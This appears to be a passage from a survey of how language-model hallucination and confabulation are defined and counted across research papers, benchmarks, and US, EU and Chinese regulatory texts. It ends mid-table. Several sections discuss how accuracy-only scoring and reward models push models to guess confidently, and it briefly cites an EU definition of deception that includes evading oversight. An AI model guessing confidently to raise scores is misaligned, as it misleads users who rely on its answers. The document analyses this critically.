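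The grouping step can go wrong. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put the two answers in different groups and predicted a confabulation, although both were right.

Longer texts need an extra step, because a model may mention different facts each time it writes a biography. The researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and measured how much new answers to those questions varied. This identified false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

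### Confabulation as an error that persists

Kim and colleagues use the word almost the other way round. They ask the question again in different words, with different instructions and with different decoding settings, without adding any hints. If the original answer was wrong, the question falls into one of three categories:

- **Semantic illusion**: at least one of the new attempts gives the right answer.
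- **Expressed uncertainty**: no attempt is right, but at least one admits doubt.
- **Confabulation**: every attempt is wrong, and none admits doubt.

Only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations. The term "semantic illusion" comes from a puzzle in psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know it was Noah's ark.

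Kim and colleagues also appeal to the clinical meaning of confabulation, which they associate with missing or inaccessible memories. They reason that if a model answers a rephrased question correctly, the knowledge was available. They keep "hallucination" as the general term because "confabulation" describes only one kind of error. Whether an error counts as a confabulation depends on how many rephrasings the researchers try, since another one might produce the right answer and make the error a semantic illusion instead.

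### One question, opposite verdicts

Farquhar and colleagues introduce their definition of confabulation with a question about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. The correct answer is KRAS G12C, a mutant protein. A model sometimes gave this answer and sometimes gave KRAS G12D.

The table extends the example to three hypothetical models. Each first gives the wrong answer, G12D, and then answers ten more times as shown. Rephrasing the question doesn't change the mix of answers.

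| Ten further answers | Semantic entropy | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| G12C six times, G12D four times | 0.67 | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| G12D ten times | 0 | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| G12D four times, G12V three times, G12R three times | 1.09 | Confabulation | Confabulation |

The two definitions agree only on the last model, which gives several different wrong answers and never the right one. They classify the first two in opposite ways. Yarin Gal co-authored both papers, so the disagreement is not between distant fields.

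Both papers link confabulation to missing knowledge but disagree about how to tell when knowledge is missing. Farquhar and colleagues treat variation in a model's answers as a sign that it does not know. Kim and colleagues argue that one correct answer among them shows that the model can access the knowledge.

That inference is risky when the question has few possible answers. A model that guesses at random on a yes-or-no question will be right at least once in ten independent attempts with a probability of

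$$1-\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10}\approx 99.9\%$$

The model's errors would nearly always count as semantic illusions, even though it had no knowledge. This is much less likely with an open question, such as one asking for a birthday.

The choice of definition matters in practice because a developer might buy a "confabulation detector" based on semantic entropy, expecting it to find the persistent errors that Kim and colleagues describe. The detector would give the second model an entropy of 0, the same as a model that was always right. The remedies also differ, since asking again can expose the first model's error, while the second model's probably needs outside information or more training.

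"Confabulation" is currently used in both a narrow and a broad sense. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, from April 2026, uses it for answers that are arbitrary or inconsistent across repeated attempts, and notes that others call this "fabrication". NIST, the US standards agency, uses it more broadly, for confidently stated false content.

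A single reply is not enough to identify a confabulation in either technical sense. A user who receives the wrong birthday in (d) can check that it is false, but cannot tell whether the chatbot would give another date next time. In the trial on which (d) is based, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates, which fits the definition used by Farquhar and colleagues. Under Kim and colleagues' definition, the error would be a confabulation only if every rephrasing of the question also failed to produce the right date or an admission of doubt.

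## What a hallucination rate counts

A hallucination rate is the number of hallucinations divided by some total. Researchers have to decide what to count as a hallucination and what total to divide by, and either decision can reverse the ranking of two models. Several teams have audited published papers to find out what researchers count.

### What researchers say they count

For *AI Hallucinations*, Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta searched fourteen databases for records from January 2013 to the start of October 2023. Of the 3,753 they found, 333 defined hallucination in language models or relied on another paper's definition. They excluded other senses, such as enlarging images of faces, so the inconsistency they report goes beyond the old split between images and text. Translation papers alone described hallucinated output as "fluent but irrelevant", "fluent but inadequate" or "abnormal and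 unrelated", though the last need not be fluent.

The review's searches were uneven. Google Scholar returned 17,000 records, too many to read, so the review kept only the 89 that contained exact phrases such as "AI hallucination". It is therefore better evidence of how many definitions exist than of how common each one is.

Venkit and colleagues (2024) examined 103 papers on language processing and surveyed 171 practitioners. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026), the study found shifting definitions of "hallucination" and a gap between how researchers define the word and how users experience the errors. Kim and colleagues cite the same study as finding that the share of papers defining the term has fallen steadily since 2021.

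Definitions should matter most where people label hallucinations by hand, because annotators need instructions. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) reviews 64 such evaluations, selected from 12,418 papers from 2019 to 2024. Most compared the output with its source, and only seven used outside knowledge. Eleven did not make clear what the annotators had checked the text against. Of the 64, five gave no definition of hallucination, and 27 did not report how far the annotators agreed with one another.

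Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers from five major conferences, published between 2021 and 2025. All were about text and had "hallucination" in the title.

| Definition of hallucination | Papers |
|---|---|
| Confident or plausible error | 32 (35%) |
| Any factual error, however it is worded | 36 (40%) |
| Output unfaithful to a supplied text | 19 (21%) |
| Output inconsistent with itself | 4 (4%) |

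In this sample, most papers define hallucination as some kind of factual error, but Schmidtová and colleagues found that most evaluations check faithfulness to a source. Much of the difference comes from the samples, since nearly half of the 64 evaluations were of summaries. The categories are also rough. Kim and colleagues list *HalluLens* under "any factual error", although Bang and colleagues wrote it partly to argue that factual errors and hallucinations are different problems.

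Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 researchers who were first authors on hallucination papers. Of these, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work did so. The survey is small, but the gap is too large for a few unusual answers to explain.

### What detectors flag

Kim and colleagues propose using the rephrasing test described earlier to make that distinction. They sort errors into semantic illusions (at least one rephrasing gets the right answer), confabulations (every attempt is flatly wrong) and expressed uncertainty, which they do not count as hallucination.

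The test used two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with short factual questions and no supporting documents. Each question had 30 paraphrases, combined with several instructions and five decoding settings. About ten paraphrases were enough to produce labels similar to those from all 30, with an agreement of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

The labels depended heavily on the instructions. Three of the instructions asked only for a short answer, while a fourth added "If uncertain, say: I don't know." The table gives shares of the questions that the models originally answered wrongly.

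| Label | Three instructions | With the fourth added |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |
| Counted as hallucination | 98% | 68% |

With the same models and questions, one extra instruction removed almost a third of these questions from the hallucination count. Two laboratories could apply this definition correctly and still publish very different rates because only one of them told the model it could say it didn't know.

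Kim and colleagues then re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Seven look for signs of uncertainty in the wording, the model's internal activity or how much its answers vary. Most of these seven score each answer from 0 to 1, where a higher score means a hallucination is more likely.

| Label of the question | Average score | Errors not flagged |
|---|---|---|
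| Three instructions: confabulation | 0.54 | 34.2% |
| Three instructions: semantic illusion | 0.43 | 35.6% |
| Three instructions: expressed uncertainty | 0.61 | 22.9% |
| With the fourth: confabulation | 0.42 | 50.4% |
| With the fourth: semantic illusion | 0.42 | 35.9% |
| With the fourth: expressed uncertainty | 0.57 | 30.8% |

The detectors gave their highest scores to expressed uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues do not regard as hallucination. A developer could therefore report good results for a detector that mostly finds cases where the model already admits doubt. With the fourth instruction, which invited the model to say that it did not know, the detectors missed half of the remaining confabulations. Users are least likely to notice these errors because the model stated them without expressing doubt.

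The finding is weaker than it appears. Scores varied more among the seven methods, with standard deviations of about 0.2 to 0.3, than they did between labels. The labels also apply to whole questions rather than individual answers. A question is labelled as expressed uncertainty if the model admitted doubt under any condition, but the detectors were given only the original question. Some of the answers they flagged may therefore have been falsehoods stated without doubt, which are hallucinations under Kim and colleagues' own definition of a confident answer. The results support the narrower claim that these methods work best on questions where the model can be brought to admit doubt.

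The labels also affect how well a correction method seems to work. With the three instructions, the uncertainty-based methods corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 3.9% of the confabulations. If the flagged errors in a test were 60% semantic illusions and 40% confabulations, such a method would correct about 19% of all flagged errors. With the proportions reversed, it would correct about 14%. Methods that supply outside knowledge did better on confabulations, correcting about 20%.

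### Three totals

Suppose that everyone agrees on which answers are hallucinations. They still have to agree on the total. A test of factual questions usually sorts the answers into right, wrong and abstained. The wrong birthday in output (d) is a wrong answer, and "I don't know" in output (e) is an abstention. If $R$, $W$ and $A$ are the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, there are three rates in use:

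$$\text{per question}=\frac{W}{R+W+A},\qquad \text{per attempt}=\frac{W}{R+W},\qquad \text{per miss}=\frac{W}{W+A}$$

A "miss" here is any question that the model does not answer correctly, whether it gives a wrong answer or abstains.

Two hypothetical models each receive 100 questions. Model A answers 90 correctly and 8 incorrectly, and abstains on 2. Model B answers 50 correctly and 20 incorrectly, and abstains on 30.

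| Rate | Model A | Model B | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per question | 8/100 = 8% | 20/100 = 20% | A |
| Per attempt | 8/98 ≈ 8% | 20/70 ≈ 29% | A |
| Per miss | 8/10 = 80% | 20/50 = 40% | B |

All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The rate per question is the chance that someone who asks one of these questions will get a false answer. The rate per attempt is the chance that an answer the model gives is false. The rate per miss is how often the model guesses instead of abstaining when it lacks the right answer. In those cases, model A nearly always guesses and model B abstains more often than not.

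Someone choosing a model to answer questions like these should prefer A, which gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The rate per miss is useful when the next questions are much harder. If both models lack most of the answers, A could give more wrong ones than the other model because it guesses more often when it lacks the answer.

The rate per miss can also get worse when a model improves. Suppose model B learns the answers to 25 of the 30 questions it used to abstain on and otherwise stays the same. It now gives 75 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and abstains 5 times. Its rate per question is still 20%, and its rate per attempt falls to 21%. But its rate per miss doubles from 40% to 80%, although it gives no new wrong answers.

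The other two rates also have weaknesses. A model that always abstains has a per-question rate of 0% but is useless. A model that answers only one easy question, and gets it right, has a per-attempt rate of 0%. Readers can detect both cases if the test results also include how many questions the model answered correctly and how many it declined.

### The totals in real tests

SimpleQA, a test from OpenAI, consists of short factual questions that each have one correct answer. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, a version of ChatGPT compares each response with the correct answer and grades it "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". These grades are enough to calculate all three rates.

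Kalai and colleagues give results for two models from 2025 in OpenAI's announcement of their paper on hallucination. The last three rows of the table below can be calculated from the first three.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong per question | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong per attempt | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong per miss | 33% | 99% |

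The announcement calls the rate per question the "rate of hallucination". By that measure, o4-mini hallucinated almost three times as often as the newer model, and it also did worse on the other two measures. But the choice of total affects how good the newer model looks. A reader might accept its hallucination rate of 26% and be surprised to learn that most of the answers it gave were wrong.

OpenAI estimates that about 3% of the questions in SimpleQA are faulty, for example because they are ambiguous or because websites disagree about the answer. These faults hardly matter when a model gets 75% of all the questions wrong. But Kalai and colleagues note that some systems now answer almost every SimpleQA question correctly. For those systems, the faulty questions could make up most of the remaining "hallucinations".

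Tests based on documents need a different calculation. The company Vectara, for example, has models summarise documents and uses a program called HHEM to judge the summaries. Müller, Steiger and colleagues describe HHEM as a faithfulness classifier, meaning it is trained to judge whether a text agrees with its source. Such tests compare the summary only with the document, so a strict judge would flag the date in output (c) even though it is true.

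The natural total for such a test is the number of summaries. The rate per miss has no equivalent here, because the model always has the information in front of it. Longer summaries make more claims, so they are more likely to contain an error, as with the sentence version of CHAIR. The evaluator also has to decide whether to count refusals in the total. If a model refuses to summarise 20 of 100 documents and makes an unsupported claim in 4 of the other 80, its rate is 5% without the refusals and 4% with them.

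An automatic judge adds errors of its own, which matter more as hallucinations become rarer. Let $h$ be the true share of summaries with a hallucination, $m$ the share of those that the judge misses, and $f$ the share of good summaries that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

$$h(1-m)+(1-h)f$$

Suppose that 2% of a model's summaries contain a hallucination, and that an automated judge misses 20% of those and wrongly flags 3% of the others. The measured rate would be about 4.5%, more than twice the true rate, and roughly two thirds of the flagged summaries would contain no hallucination. This invented example illustrates why Müller, Steiger and colleagues say that automated judges need to be checked against human judges.

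AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis, uses the rate per miss and calls it the "hallucination rate". A score of 60% means that when the model did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 60% of the time and otherwise abstained. The score alone does not show what share of all the model's answers are false.

To work that out, a reader also needs the share of questions that the model answered correctly:

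$$\text{wrong per question}=\text{wrong per miss}\times(1-\text{share right})$$

A model with a much higher "hallucination rate" per miss can still state fewer falsehoods. For example, a model that answered 90% of the questions correctly and had a rate per miss of 60% would give wrong answers to 6% of all questions. A model that answered 40% correctly and had a rate of 15% would give wrong answers to 9%.

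None of these rates measures whether a user would notice the error. The System Hallucination Scale asks users to judge a chatbot's reliability by responding to ten statements, which produce a score from −1 to +1, where higher is better. Müller, Steiger and colleagues tested it with 193 people who were asked to provoke hallucinations with their own prompts. On average, they gave the chatbots 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for how easily they could verify the sources and 0.09 for presenting information without deception. Despite its name, the scale does not count hallucinations, and the researchers did not check whether any response was true.

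### How scoring rewards a guess

Many of the best-known tests of language models report accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right, rather than a hallucination rate. They score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this is a major reason why models still hallucinate.

They begin with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned. By their analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if everything in the text is true.

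Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but developers who want high accuracy scores have a reason not to do this. Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of answering correctly, and a right answer earns one point while a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing. Guessing then earns $p$ points on average, so it scores better than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right, even the 1 in 365 chance of guessing a birthday at random.

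Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests, including GPQA (science questions), SWE-bench (software repair) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine grade answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest that admitting ignorance could score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. The instructions would set a confidence threshold $t$ and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points. Abstaining still scores 0, while an attempt is worth on average

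$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 50% the penalty is 1 point, so a model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. With a threshold of 90% the penalty is 9 points. Some exams for people already work this way, such as India's entrance tests for engineering and medicine, as did earlier versions of the American SAT.

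Applying the penalties to the SimpleQA results gives these scores per 100 questions:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy alone) | 22 | 24 |
| 1 | −4 | −51 |
| 9 | −212 | −651 |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but any penalty above about 0.04 of a point for each wrong answer reverses the order. The comparison is only illustrative, because neither model was told of a penalty, and o4-mini might have abstained more if it had been.

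Model A has more right answers and fewer wrong ones than model B, so it scores higher however heavily wrong answers are penalized, even though the rate per miss ranks B first.

Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the main tests instead of adding more hallucination tests, because a model that abstains when it should may do well on a special test and still fall in the rankings people look at. The tests also need to state the threshold. A more severe penalty favors models that abstain more often, so a test that hides its penalty is unfair. If the threshold is stated, a single model can do well at every level by adjusting when it answers. Evaluators can check whether it does by comparing its errors and right answers at several thresholds.

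*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that tests reward guessing and finds the same incentive in training. Developers often train a chat model with a reward model, a second program that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. People tend to prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so the chat model may learn to sound confident whether or not it is right. If so, correcting how tests are scored would remove only part of the reward for guessing.

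A more basic disagreement is over whether hallucinations are avoidable. Kalai and colleagues say they are, because a model can always abstain. Müller, Steiger and colleagues compare this with a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. The two groups define hallucination differently, which partly explains the disagreement. Xu and colleagues count any mismatch between the model's output and the correct output, which appears to include "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues don't count abstentions, so by their definition a model that always abstained would never hallucinate.

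It is also unclear how much of current models' guessing is due to the tests. The mathematics shows that guessing raises an accuracy score, but not that developers have trained their models to guess for that reason, and the announcement says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". OpenAI's results suggest that a developer can reduce guessing without waiting for the tests to change. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions, compared with 1% for o4-mini, and its accuracy was only two points lower.

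The proposed scoring suits questions with a single answer better than longer texts. Kalai and colleagues would count a biography as an error if it contained any falsehood, though they acknowledge that it would be natural to consider how many it contained. They also concede that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" leave out hedged answers. If a chatbot replies "I am not sure, but maybe 7 March" and the date is wrong, a test with only those three grades must treat the reply like either the unhedged falsehood in output (d) or the plain "I don't know" in output (e).

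## Definitions in laws, standards and codes

Some official texts call false or unsupported output "hallucination" or "confabulation", though not all of them define the term. Others require output or data to be accurate, without using a special term for the problem. Texts from the United States, the European Union and China differ on whether output has to be false to count as a problem, what it should be compared with, and who has to act.

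### Two definitions in one American document

NIST AI 600-1, the July 2024 volume on generative AI in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, gives a detailed definition. It describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and suggests actions to manage them. Its use is voluntary.

The second risk is confabulation, which the opening list defines as producing "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users. Two pages later, a section on confabulation gives nearly the same definition, then adds output that diverges "from the prompts or other input" and output that contradicts something the system generated earlier in the same context.

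The additions bring in the older research sense of hallucination as unfaithfulness to a source. The section links to the survey by Ji and colleagues, among other works. But the additions do not mention falsehood or confidence, so the same output can count as a hallucination under one passage and not the other.

| Output | Opening list | Section on confabulation |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Unrelated translation | Probably: it misinforms the reader about the German | Yes: it diverges from the input |
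| (b) Repeated "the ferry leaves" | Unclear: "erroneous" may cover it | Probably |
| (c) Summary with a true date added | No | Unclear: an addition may or may not "diverge" |
| (d) Wrong birthday, flatly stated | Yes | Yes |
| (e) "I don't know" | No | No |
| (f) Missing penicillin allergy | Probably not | Unclear: an omission may or may not "diverge" |
| A correction of the birthday in (d) | No | Yes, read literally: it contradicts the earlier answer |

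The last row shows only that the wider definition has no conflict policy, which is Liu and colleagues' term for a rule about what to do when two references disagree. NIST presumably did not intend to discourage corrections. The same gap matters more when a source is wrong. If an article gives the wrong year for a treaty, a summary that repeats the year counts as a hallucination under the first part of the definition, and one that corrects it counts as a hallucination under the second. The model could avoid both only by leaving the year out or attributing it to the article.

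NIST's examples include a confabulated summary of a patient's records, which could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment. A model may also give invented citations, or logical steps in support of a wrong answer, and either can make people trust the answer more. Another example is a model that falsely claims to be human. A footnote adds that confabulated falsehoods are mostly a problem in text, because users may want invention in images, audio and video. This allows for the kind of invented detail that Baker and Kanade wanted in enlarged photographs, but gives little guidance on captions, which are text about images.

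According to a footnote on the choice of word, some commenters on the document objected that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to a machine. The document also lists inappropriate anthropomorphism among the risks it covers. "Confabulation" is a clinical term, so it is open to the same objection.

### What NIST suggests measuring

The volume labels each suggested action with the risks it addresses. Ten of the actions under the heading "Measure" carry the label "Confabulation":

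- compare models on sets of benchmarks before choosing one to train further or to combine with retrieval;
- evaluate claims about a model's capabilities with empirically validated methods;
- use a purpose-built test environment, such as NIST's Dioptra;
- avoid drawing general conclusions from narrow or anecdotal tests;
- check the sources and citations in the system's output, both before release and afterwards;
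- verify that the system can monitor its output and recover from errors when security problems arise;
- apply techniques for explaining a model's output, for example by changing the prompt and comparing the results;
- show that each measure captures the concept it is supposed to capture, and estimate its errors;
- set up ways to identify new risks, including by consulting outsiders;
- test the system in real-world conditions.

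Only two of the ten, checking citations and applying explanation techniques, carry no other label. The other eight are good practice for testing almost anything. None of them specifies a set of questions, a formula for a hallucination rate or a passing score.

Two more direct checks, comparing output with known correct answers and fact-checking, appear elsewhere in the volume. NIST labels both "Information Integrity", a separate risk concerning the spread of misleading content. The document connects the two risks by warning that confabulations can become misinformation, but someone who searched the tables only for "Confabulation" would miss both checks.

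The confabulation label also appears outside the "Measure" tables, on actions such as setting minimum performance thresholds before releasing a system, monitoring the system afterwards, and recording errors and near misses. Each organisation has to choose its own thresholds.

The action on whether a measure captures its concept comes closest to addressing the problem of definition. SimpleQA, for instance, would be a reasonable measure of the false answers in NIST's opening list, but it supplies no documents, so it can't measure how often a model diverges from its input. A test that checks summaries against articles can measure that divergence, but not how often a model gives false answers in general. To follow this advice, an organisation would first have to decide which of NIST's two definitions it was measuring.

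The volume lists defining key terms consistently as one of the tools that organisations can use to govern AI. It also states that a glossary of terms for managing the risks of generative AI will follow.

### A source of risk in the EU's code

In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice to help companies comply with the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* is for providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the obligations for these models.

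Signing the code is voluntary, but the obligations behind it are law. They took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission starting a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

An appendix to the chapter lists "model propensities", or behavioral tendencies, that could be sources of systemic risk. The fourth is a tendency "to 'hallucinate', to produce misinformation, or to obscure sources of information". The list has separate items for "lack of performance reliability", discriminatory bias, and a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, for example to deceive people.

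The drafters probably put "hallucinate" in quotation marks to show that they did not mean it literally. They also put "power-seeking" and "colluding" in quotation marks. But the chapter does not define "hallucinate", and its glossary has no entry for it or for "misinformation".

It is also unclear how the three parts of the item relate. They might be three separate tendencies, or "hallucinate" might get its meaning from the other two. An invented citation would arguably fit all three. A true answer that gives no source might obscure where the information came from without being a hallucination in the public sense. The true date in output (c) would be a hallucination to Maynez and colleagues, but hardly misinformation.

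"Deception" does have an entry, which defines it as behaviour that "systematically produce[s] false beliefs in others", including behaviour that helps a model to evade oversight. The definition does not mention intention, so its literal wording overlaps with "hallucination", which is undefined. For example, it could cover a model that gives every user the same false answer because it learned a myth from its training data. Few people would call that deception, and the chapter's rules on interpretation favour reading its terms in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

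### What the code requires of a provider

Hallucination is only a possible source of systemic risk, not one of the four risks that every signatory has to assess. Those are contributions to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and accidents, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation involves the "strategic distortion" of what people do or believe, so getting someone's birthday wrong by accident would not qualify.

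For other risks, the European Commission chapter sets out a process:

1. The provider lists risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The examples it has to draw on include risks from "false content".
2. It analyses the nature and the possible sources of each risk. This is where a tendency to hallucinate comes in.
3. It decides which of the risks are systemic.
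4. For each systemic risk, it develops scenarios, evaluates the model with up-to-date methods, and estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be.
5. It applies its own criteria for an acceptable risk, with a safety margin. If the risk is not acceptable, it has to reduce the risk or hold back the model.

If a company found that its model gives false advice on drug doses and that millions of people use the model for medical questions, it might conclude that hallucination is a source of systemic risk to public health. It would then have to carry out the last two steps for that risk. If it concluded that false answers posed no systemic risk, the chapter would not require it to test separately how often the model hallucinates.

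A company could argue for the second conclusion. A systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Weaker models also give false medical advice, often more of it, so the risk may not seem specific to advanced models. The text does not settle the matter, but the best reply is probably that people trust an advanced model with more serious questions and check its answers less.

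If the company does treat hallucination as a source of systemic risk, it still has to decide what counts as hallucination. The chapter normally calls for risk levels based on a model's capabilities, but hallucination is a tendency rather than a capability. For risks other than the four specified, the company may set other criteria if such levels are unsuitable. It could therefore choose its own definition of hallucination and its own limit, although it would have to justify the criteria.

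Providers also have two more general duties. A provider's report to the EU's AI Office has to include a high-level description of the model's propensities, which could include hallucination. The provider also has to report serious incidents that its model led to, directly or indirectly. The initial report is normally due within 10 days after the provider learns that its model was involved in a death, or 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. The definition of hallucination hardly matters for incident reporting, because the duty depends on the harm. It could apply whether a summary invented a dose or omitted a penicillin allergy.

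### Accuracy in the AI Act and the GDPR

Two European laws can apply to the same errors without using the word "hallucination". Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their lifetime. The provider must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used in the system's instructions.

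Article 15 applies to whole systems in particular uses, whereas the code's safety chapter applies to the models inside them. If recruitment software invented a criminal conviction when summarising an application, that would be a matter of accuracy under Article 15. The article would not normally apply to a general-purpose chatbot that gave the wrong opening year for the Eiffel Tower.

Article 15 does not prescribe a particular measure of accuracy, and some measures do not show how often a system gives false answers. On SimpleQA, for instance, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gave far more wrong answers. If a provider declared only the share of right answers, a buyer could not tell how often the system was wrong and how often it abstained.

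The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers only personal data, but its standard is in some ways stricter. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Whoever is responsible for the data must take every reasonable step to correct or erase anything that is inaccurate given what the data are for.

The wrong birthday in output (d) is a clear example if the scientist is alive, because it is false information about an identifiable person. The rule applies regardless of whether the chatbot sounded confident, and whether it made up the date or copied it from a newspaper. The rule also covers outdated claims, which some definitions of hallucination leave out, such as the claim that Thierry Henry still managed Monaco.

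The duty to correct data fits a database better than a language model. If a model gives a different wrong birthday for a person each time it is asked, as DeepSeek-V3 did, there may be no single false entry to correct. A company could filter the model's answers or train it to decline to answer, but neither is quite the same as correcting a record.

NIST also mentions this overlap. In its section on privacy, it notes that a model's inferences about someone can harm that person even when they are inaccurate, and gives confabulations as an example. An organisation using the NIST document could therefore classify the wrong birthday under either heading. The GDPR, though, would not cover the false date of the Eiffel Tower's opening, because it applies only to personal data.

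### China's definition of hallucination

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, defines hallucination in a general document on AI risks, the *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), but uses other terms in a more detailed standard. The framework describes a hallucination as "untruthful or unreasonable content" that a model presents as fact. The definition appears under the heading "Risks of unreliable output".

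Like the public sense of the word, this definition does not require a source document. The model must present the content as fact, which would exclude a story and probably a clearly hedged answer. "Unreasonable" is broader than "false" because it also covers bad advice, such as treating a broken leg with tea, which is an instruction and so not strictly true or false.

The document later lists hallucinations alongside "erroneous decisions" as a danger in areas such as finance, energy, self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. This wording distinguishes hallucinations from wrong decisions, much as Liu and colleagues separate a false claim about a web page from a poor choice of action.

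TC260's proposed remedies are general. It recommends using truthful and precise training data, and technology to identify "unexpected, untruthful, and inaccurate outputs". That recommendation is in the part on cognitive risks, such as propaganda and information bubbles, while the definition of hallucination is in the part on model flaws.

TC260 released a second version of the framework on 15 September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* summarises the main changes, which include a new category for wider effects on society and the environment, and five levels of risk from low to extremely serious. The level depends on how people use a system, how widely they use it and how capable it is, so a false drug dose in a hospital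 system could be assigned a higher level than the same falsehood in a quiz game.

### Inaccurate and unreliable content in China's standard

The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is a more detailed national standard for generative AI services. Numbered GB/T 45654-2025, it took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers services offered to the public, mainly those that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and supports their registration with the authorities. It defines seven terms of its own, but hallucination is not one of them.

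The standard instead lists 31 risks in training data and generated content. The last two come closest to hallucination:

- **Inaccurate content** is "grossly inconsistent with common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception".
- **Unreliable content** contains no gross errors but "cannot help the user".

The standard associates these two risks with services that have higher safety requirements, such as medical information, psychological counselling and finance. A separate rule requires all providers to use technical measures to reduce errors and make output more helpful.

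"Mainstream perception" is an unusual test of accuracy. Content that repeats a widely believed myth is consistent with mainstream perception, while a true but unfamiliar claim may not be. A little-known scientist's birthday isn't common knowledge, so output (d) might fall outside "inaccurate content", although the general duty to reduce errors would still cover it.

The word "unreliable" also has different meanings in the two documents, at least in English translation. In the 2024 framework, unreliable output means hallucinations, including false ones. In the standard, which TC260 also administers, unreliable content is free of gross errors but useless. Output (b), the translation that repeats "the ferry leaves", would probably be unreliable in the standard's sense.

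The honest abstention in output (e), "I don't know", might also count as one of the listed risks because it may not help the user, even though it contains no error. Kalai and colleagues, by contrast, want tests to encourage models to abstain when they are uncertain.

### How the Chinese test works

Unlike the American and European texts, the standard sets a passing score. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. People then check the answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random, and software checks the answers to at least 1,000. If $n$ is the number of answers in a check and $r$ is the number that contain any of the 31 risks, the "qualified rate" is

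$$1-\frac{r}{n}$$

Both checks must give a rate of at least 90%, so a model can fail on up to 100 of 1,000 answers.

Most of the 31 risks are unrelated to truth, such as discrimination, breach of copyright, invasion of privacy and promoting separatism. The bank must have at least 50 questions for each of the first 17 risks but only 20 for each of the others, so as few as 40 of the 2,000 questions could be about inaccurate or unreliable content. A model could fail all 40 in a sample of 1,000 and still have a qualified rate of 96%.

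This is an extreme case. A provider can include more questions on accuracy, and an answer to a question on another subject also fails if the checkers find it grossly inaccurate. But when the qualified rate is 96%, the remaining 4% of answers could all be hallucinations or include none, so the hallucination rate can't be calculated from the qualified rate.

The standard has no separate score for accuracy. The reviewer assesses it by checking the provider's technical documents for measures to improve accuracy and reliability. This part of the review does not test whether the measures work.

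The standard also requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal or unhealthy content, and to answer all others. Testers ask at least 300 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including Chinese history, geography and health, and it may refuse no more than 5% of them. The standard does not specify whether "I don't know" counts as a refusal. If it does, a model that gave that answer to 16 of 300 questions would fail.

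### The texts side by side

"Reference" in this table means what a judge would compare the output or data with.

| Text | Term | Definition | Reference | Legal force | Test specified |
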